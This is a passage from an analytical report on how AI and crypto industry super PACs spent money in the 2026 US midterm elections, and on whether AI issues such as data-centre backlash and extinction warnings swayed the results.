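American voters elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, two months after the September warnings. The most detailed evidence about AI's role concerns super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs spent a combined $250 million. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Across those twelve races,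 the super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their side also won every safe seat where they spent money, but White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) notes that those candidates would have won anyway.

These totals combine two industries, so we can learn little about AI from them. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races as of late October. The AI groups had spent far more in the primaries. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the groups changed tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

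The AI groups lost their largest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a network that supports AI safeguards and is unrelated to the London polling firm, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections, and Democrats won control of Congress, so many of those Republicans might have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI.

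Alex Bores's defeat is just as hard to interpret. He lost a Democratic primary in New York in June, after the two main AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, more than 40% of their total spending in primaries. Without that money, he might have won, or he might have lost anyway as a little-known state legislator. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

There is a stronger case that opposition to data centres affected the midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that it helped shape several key races. Voters' anger about data centres near their homes didn't depend on statements from religious or business leaders. None of this reporting attributes an election result to the September warnings about extinction. A large effect from the warnings would have been surprising, since in early summer only 6% of voters had named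 AI as one of their two most important issues.
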